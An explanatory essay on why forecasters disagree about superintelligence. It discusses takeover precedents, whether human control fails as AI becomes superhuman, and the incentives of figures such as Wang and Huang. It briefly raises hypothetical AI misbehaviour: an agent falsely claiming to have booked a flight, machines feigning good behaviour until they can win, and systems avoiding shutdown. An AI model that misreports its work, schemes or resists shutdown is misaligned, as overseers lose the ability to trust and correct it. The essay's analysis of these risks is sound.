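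Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor all thought AI could match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. This seems to be happening early. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that uses memory features designed by OpenAI.

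They also agreed that they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably do a simple chore such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A system that usually succeeds may still make an absurd mistake in an unusual case, such as booking a flight to London and then claiming to have done the job. Both camps can therefore accept that AI gets high test scores without expecting it to replace travel agents straight away.

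Both camps accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology, but they disagree about how somebody could build it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research, so most of the work could happen inside an AI company. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, so they think building it requires slow feedback from the real world.

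This disagreement affects how much control people would keep. If strong AGI required decades of use in hospitals, offices and factories, people would see its weaknesses and build safeguards as it improved. If a company could build it in a year, it might be superhuman before anybody outside had tested it. The five also disagree directly about power, which near-term predictions don't address. Narayanan and Kapoor think people could control AI by other means even if nobody solved alignment. The other three accept this for weaker systems but expect such controls to fail as machines become increasingly superhuman.

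All five nevertheless want independent auditors to examine AI systems during training, and they oppose giving current AI control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began to improve itself repeatedly.

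The two camps have found it harder to argue about superhuman ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an exchange with Alexander about their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to make humans as good at forecasting as any mind could be. They replied that he had missed the point, because they count people's tools as part of human ability. The two sides meant different things by "human ability", so a better argument about evolution would not have helped.

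Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions Kokotajlo made in 2021. They call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded in a podcast. This is only one forecaster, but his record suggests that someone can predict AI's capabilities very well and still misjudge its effects on society.

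Both camps wanted measurements that would show, before strong AGI arrived, which of them was right. In November 2025 they said they were still working on these together. Narayanan and Kapoor were also turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform industries.

Both camps expect AI systems to score high on tests, so test scores alone can't show which view is right. A better measure is how many examples a system needs to learn an unfamiliar job. A commenter on the joint essay asked whether an AI could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples or would need 10,000. If new systems could learn such jobs from a handful of examples, they would need much less of the slow feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on. Strong AGI would be hard to build in a laboratory if each job still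 took thousands of corrected mistakes, however well the systems did on tests.

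## Why the same evidence leaves people with different intuitions

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. Mathematicians had been trying since 1859 to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* that they were still checking the proof. Elon Musk nevertheless welcomed the world to the "Singularity", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", because no machine could yet drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. One reader replied that those 20 hours follow 17 years of training.

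Musk and LeCun disagreed about how much success at one task reveals about a machine's other abilities, and checking the proof about prime numbers won't settle that. People often attribute such disagreements to the precedent each person starts from, or to their profession, community or financial interests. Each explanation has some evidence behind it, though usually less than its proponents think.

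### A species, a technology or a workforce

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so people reason from things they know. Bostrom compares it to a new species, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies resemble a new workforce. Each comparison suggests a default outcome, so anyone who expects a different one has to explain why.

| AI is like | Expected outcome | Who has to argue for an exception |
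|---|---|---|
| A new species | The cleverer side takes control | Anyone who thinks people will stay in charge |
| A new technology | It spreads slowly and people run it | Anyone who predicts a takeover |
| A new workforce | Output grows, and control depends on loyalty | Anyone who is sure the workers will obey, or sure they will rebel |

A rule of thumb that goes back to Laplace shows how much the choice matters. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* similar cases, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at

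(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

About 100,000 years ago our ancestors shared the world with at least four other human species, including the Neanderthals, and all four have died out. If those are the right cases to compare with superintelligence, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6, or 83%, chance that a cleverer newcomer displaces the existing species. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), the economist Richard Lipsey and colleagues list 24 technologies that transformed whole economies, from farming to the computer. None of them overthrew its makers, so if these are the right cases, the same rule gives a chance of 1/26, or about 4%.

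Neither figure deserves much trust. The same species outlived all four of the others, so they are closer to one case than to four, and researchers still disagree about whether intelligence was the reason. None of the 24 technologies could make its own plans.

Past workforces support different intuitions about whether AI systems would seize power. Office staff almost never overthrow their employers, but the Mamluks, slaves whom Egypt's sultans had bought and trained as soldiers, took over the country in 1250 and ruled it until 1517. Someone who imagines AI systems as clerks will worry less than someone who imagines them as a slave army, even if both expect the same number of copies.

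In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) thinks most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. He lists what was normal for past technologies: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a dangerous early period, and arms races between attackers and defenders that end in a new balance. But he points out that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets, whereas AI might redesign itself.

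His list shows why the technology precedent is hard to refute. A stock-market crash, mass unemployment and a wave of hacking would all count as normal, so only a catastrophe would clearly contradict it. The species precedent has the same weakness, because if machines behave well for years, a follower of Bostrom can say they are waiting until they expect to win.

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether comparisons shape what people believe. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in a city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than those who read that it was a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues later ran similar experiments and found no such effect. Field's warnings about advanced technology also hardly changed AI experts' opinions. People may choose a precedent to illustrate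 a view they already hold.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor see no middle ground

Many people have looked for a position halfway between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think this is surprisingly hard. They regard each as a worldview whose assumptions, vocabulary, methods and ways of reading evidence support one another, so someone who takes pieces from both may end up with contradictory beliefs. They accept that this makes their own position risky, because if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

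Narayanan and Kapoor say the *AI 2027* group often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. They reply that it will look pretty much as it did in 2025. The group then asks about 2035 or 2045, and sees it as a defect that Narayanan and Kapoor offer no detailed scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only to someone who already believes that the technology determines the outcome. They expect the choices of people and governments to matter so much that very different futures remain possible.

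They describe their view as a "historically grounded default" against which to compare accounts that treat AI as exceptional. They also call it a very weak claim, almost true by definition. A default needs no special defence, so this description puts the burden of proof on the other side. But they concede that a rival worldview can seem just as obvious to the people who hold it, and Bostrom's followers could claim that a much cleverer species taking control is the default.

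The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading now, as well as about its future. A popular chart shows that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and many people take this as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. On those figures, growth fell from about 50 million new users a month to about 8 million. They add that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

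The slowdown did not last, since OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the number of users is weak evidence of how much they rely on the product. A doctor counts as a user whether they dictate notes to an AI or ask it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite surveys in which the share of American doctors who asked for such second opinions rose only from 11% to 12% in a year. They observe that both sides seem to become more certain as more such figures come out.

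People can also change their views for poor reasons. Interest in *AI as Normal Technology* surged in 2025 when GPT-5 disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because their forecast of slow change never depended on AI progress stalling. They asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product changed their minds.

Their argument against a middle ground is weaker than it first appears, because elsewhere in the same essay they divide their view into two claims. The first is that AI will change the economy slowly, and the second is that people can control it without solving alignment. They accept that somebody can consistently believe one and not the other. A person with such a middle position might expect hospitals and law firms to take decades to adopt AI, and still fear that a machine in a laboratory could escape control next year.

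### What each profession finds difficult

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the Riemann claim in a post on 22 November 2026. He wrote that many physicists would call the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He wrote as someone who had spent much of his life in mathematics and science, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argued that if AI could solve the hardest intellectual problem people had ever set themselves, it had enough raw intelligence for any other field.

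This is a natural conclusion for someone who ranks problems by the cleverness they require. But Wang's own comparison suggests that the hardest problems are not always the ones that bring power, since the atomic bomb changed the balance of power between countries, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis earns its author fame and a million-dollar prize. LeCun, who made his name in computer vision, picked driving and the physical skills of an eight-year-old as his tests.

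Both men seem to judge machines by what is difficult in their own field. A common version of this explanation is that economists look for bottlenecks, computer scientists expect gains from scale, and historians and political scientists look at institutions.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is a good example of how an economist approaches the question. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that this would cut the cost of each such task by about 14%. The total gain in productivity over the decade is then roughly

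0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.006

or a little over half of one per cent. By contrast, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Anyone who expects this to continue will doubt that Acemoglu's percentages can last ten years. If AI took over half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 25%, although it is reliable only for small changes. The two approaches differ mainly in what they assume AI will be able to do.

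The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Narayanan and Kapoor name as an influence, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries became dominant more by spreading new technologies throughout their economies than by inventing them first.

Exceptions to these patterns are easy to find. Narayanan, Kapoor, Barak and Edelman are all computer scientists, and the economist Hanson wrote a book about a society of minds copied into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's audience also affects how bold they seem. They say that only people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" could call them sceptics, and that they expect AI to have a larger effect on jobs than most economists who study the subject do.

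Opinions can vary widely within one profession. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at leading conferences. About three-quarters expected very general AI to arrive eventually. They were split on whether such systems would be hard to align, or would have reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. Many who rejected these arguments thought people would test the systems, or supervise them well enough to prevent trouble. Gates interviewed only AI researchers, so the study can't show whether economists would have answered differently.

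When FRI launched its forecasting panel in 2025, it found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. This is the best available evidence on whether profession explains the disagreement, and it counts against the idea that it explains much. It is not conclusive, because the panel mostly forecasts AI's progress and adoption, not what a superintelligence could do. Economists who agree to make regular forecasts about AI may also think about it more like computer scientists than other economists do.

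Larger differences appear between people who specialise in AI risk and people who are simply good at forecasting. In a tournament that FRI held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. About four in ten of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with about one in ten superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard AI as a leading danger. The experts' social circles might therefore explain as much of the gap as their knowledge does.

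### Clever people and religious images

In 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He argued that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control over less intelligent creatures. Einstein, he said, would have had trouble getting an unwilling cat into a carrier, and in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat emus. He also called belief in superintelligence a kind of religion, whose followers expect to build their god. He thought the idea appealed to people who prize cleverness because it makes intelligence the strongest force in the world and gives programmers the job of saving humanity.

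Scholars of religion had already noticed the resemblance. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci found themes from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world in popular books by writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These themes included escaping a flawed world for a perfect one and exchanging mortal bodies for something better. His evidence for the resemblance in those books is good, but neither Moravec nor Kurzweil was mainly warning that machines would kill everyone.

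The anthropologist Beth Singler has found religious language about AI well beyond Silicon Valley. In a 2020 article she examined tweets by people who felt "blessed by the algorithm", for example because a website had shown their work to a large audience or offered them a good job. Few of them were predicting a superintelligence, so religious language isn't a reliable sign that someone belongs to a community of believers.

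Sceptics use such language too. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people who have painted a doomer narrative'* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told a podcast in 2026 that "someday we will have God AI". He added that it was probably far off, "on biblical scales", and that no researcher had any reasonable ability to build it. He also criticised others for telling stories about the end of the world a few minutes later in the podcast.

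A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be accurate. People described nuclear war in the language of the Last Judgement, and nuclear weapons really can destroy cities. Geraci's parallels may help explain why some forecasts spread, but they don't help us estimate how many automated researchers a data centre could run.

Cegłowski's claim about cleverness implies that people who value intelligence more should be more worried about superintelligence. Researchers could test this, but nobody seems to have done so. Plenty of very clever people who work with ideas for a living, such as Davis and LeCun, are sceptics. Michie's poll from the early 1970s also shows that worry about machine takeover is older than the online communities Cegłowski had in mind. And AI Impacts found newcomers to the subject just as worried as everyone else, which would be surprising if the belief came mainly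 from membership of a small group.

Background does seem to matter in other ways. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. That is a wide gap between people who attended the same conferences and read many of the same papers. The survey can't show what caused it, and it concerns dates rather than power.

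### Wang's warning and Huang's dismissals

AI companies may profit from claims that their products are extremely powerful, and Wang's post contains several such claims. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that AI would probably end up "vastly outperforming the best humans" in nearly every field. He wrote that the only obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Narayanan and Kapoor might well accept this list, but they would expect overcoming these obstacles to take decades.

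Wang also wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The number has no unit, so it is less precise than it sounds. He said the industry should reject a "handover" of society to AI and do something "meaningfully different" from what it was doing.

Parts of what Wang said went against Meta's interests. He praised a competitor's achievement, and his warning gave politicians a reason to restrict his industry. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari and Senator Bernie Sanders responded the same day by calling for a ban on superintelligence. Wang also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety.

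Other parts fit Meta's interests well. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should step in. In a second post, Wang recalled that Mark Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies, including Meta, to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing self-improvement. Meta's models trail those of its rivals, according to Hindustan Times. A company that is behind would lose less from such a rule than the leaders would, and might catch up. But Meta's interest doesn't make the proposal bad, and everyone would gain from it if self-improvement is as dangerous as Wang fears.

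Huang has said nearly the opposite. In September 2026 he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). He does consider AI powerful, having announced earlier that month that AGI had arrived, trained on Nvidia's chips (Duprey, 2026, *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*). A chip company would benefit most if AI were highly capable and posed little danger.

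CBS News asked Huang why people should trust him, given Nvidia's incentives. He answered that the company's value would fall if AI were not safe. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*, points out that Nvidia could sell chips both for full-speed AI development and for defending against rogue AI. Ten days after the interview, Nvidia released a system for controlling AI agents. Nvidia's interest in selling chips is therefore a less obvious explanation for his optimism, although a long pause in AI development would presumably hurt the company more than better security would help it.

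Huang questions other people's motives in turn. According to *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026), he suggests that AI companies want to escape existing laws. On the podcast he had asked whether they wanted new regulations that would "suffocate startups". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he has also suggested some of the talk is meant to win business for the cybersecurity industry. Different people could have different motives, and one law could both burden startups and protect large companies from lawsuits. But Huang also admitted that he didn't know what the motives were.

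Huang's objection to numerical estimates is stronger. When asked about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang said it was "not grounded on science". Hinton had called such figures a "wild guess". But Huang has not shown any calculation behind his 0% either. His estimate also only covers the period up to 2030, so even if it is right, we can't infer from it what a superintelligence built in 2040 could do.

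A little arithmetic shows why it matters whether a statement suits the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If an executive would make it 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

If the claim would harm the executive's interests, he might make it 30% of the time when it is true and only 5% of the time when it is false. Hearing it should raise the estimate to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%.

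By this test, Huang's most informative remark may be from August 2026, when he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A slower pace would mean fewer chip sales. Wang's doubts about human control are also better evidence than his praise for AI, though he risked little by voicing them because, as he pointed out, the leaders of other companies had already said much the same. Hinton gave up more in 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

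Even when someone gives something up to make a claim, that mainly shows that they believe it. Financial interests don't seem to lead everyone in AI to make dramatic claims. In Field's small survey, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think that others overstate the risks. People on different sides of the debate also have something to gain, as companies do. Safety researchers need funding, Yudkowsky and Soares have sold a book about the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor are writing one about why AI is a normal technology.

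### Kekulé's snake

The chemist August Kekulé said he discovered the structure of benzene while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail and realised that the carbon atoms might form a ring. Dreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but later experiments confirmed that benzene is a ring. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

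Bostrom could be right about what a superintelligence would do even if Cegłowski is right about why programmers like the idea. Likewise, Huang could be protecting his sales and still be right that AI won't end the world by 2030.

The origin of a belief matters when the believer has nothing else to support it. People who expect a takeover only because the story feels familiar should become less confident when they learn that it resembles old prophecies. The same applies to people who dismiss the danger only because electricity spread slowly, once they notice that other precedents suggest a different answer. But Karnofsky got his figure of 317 million copies by dividing one published number by another, so readers who distrust his motives can redo the calculation with different numbers.
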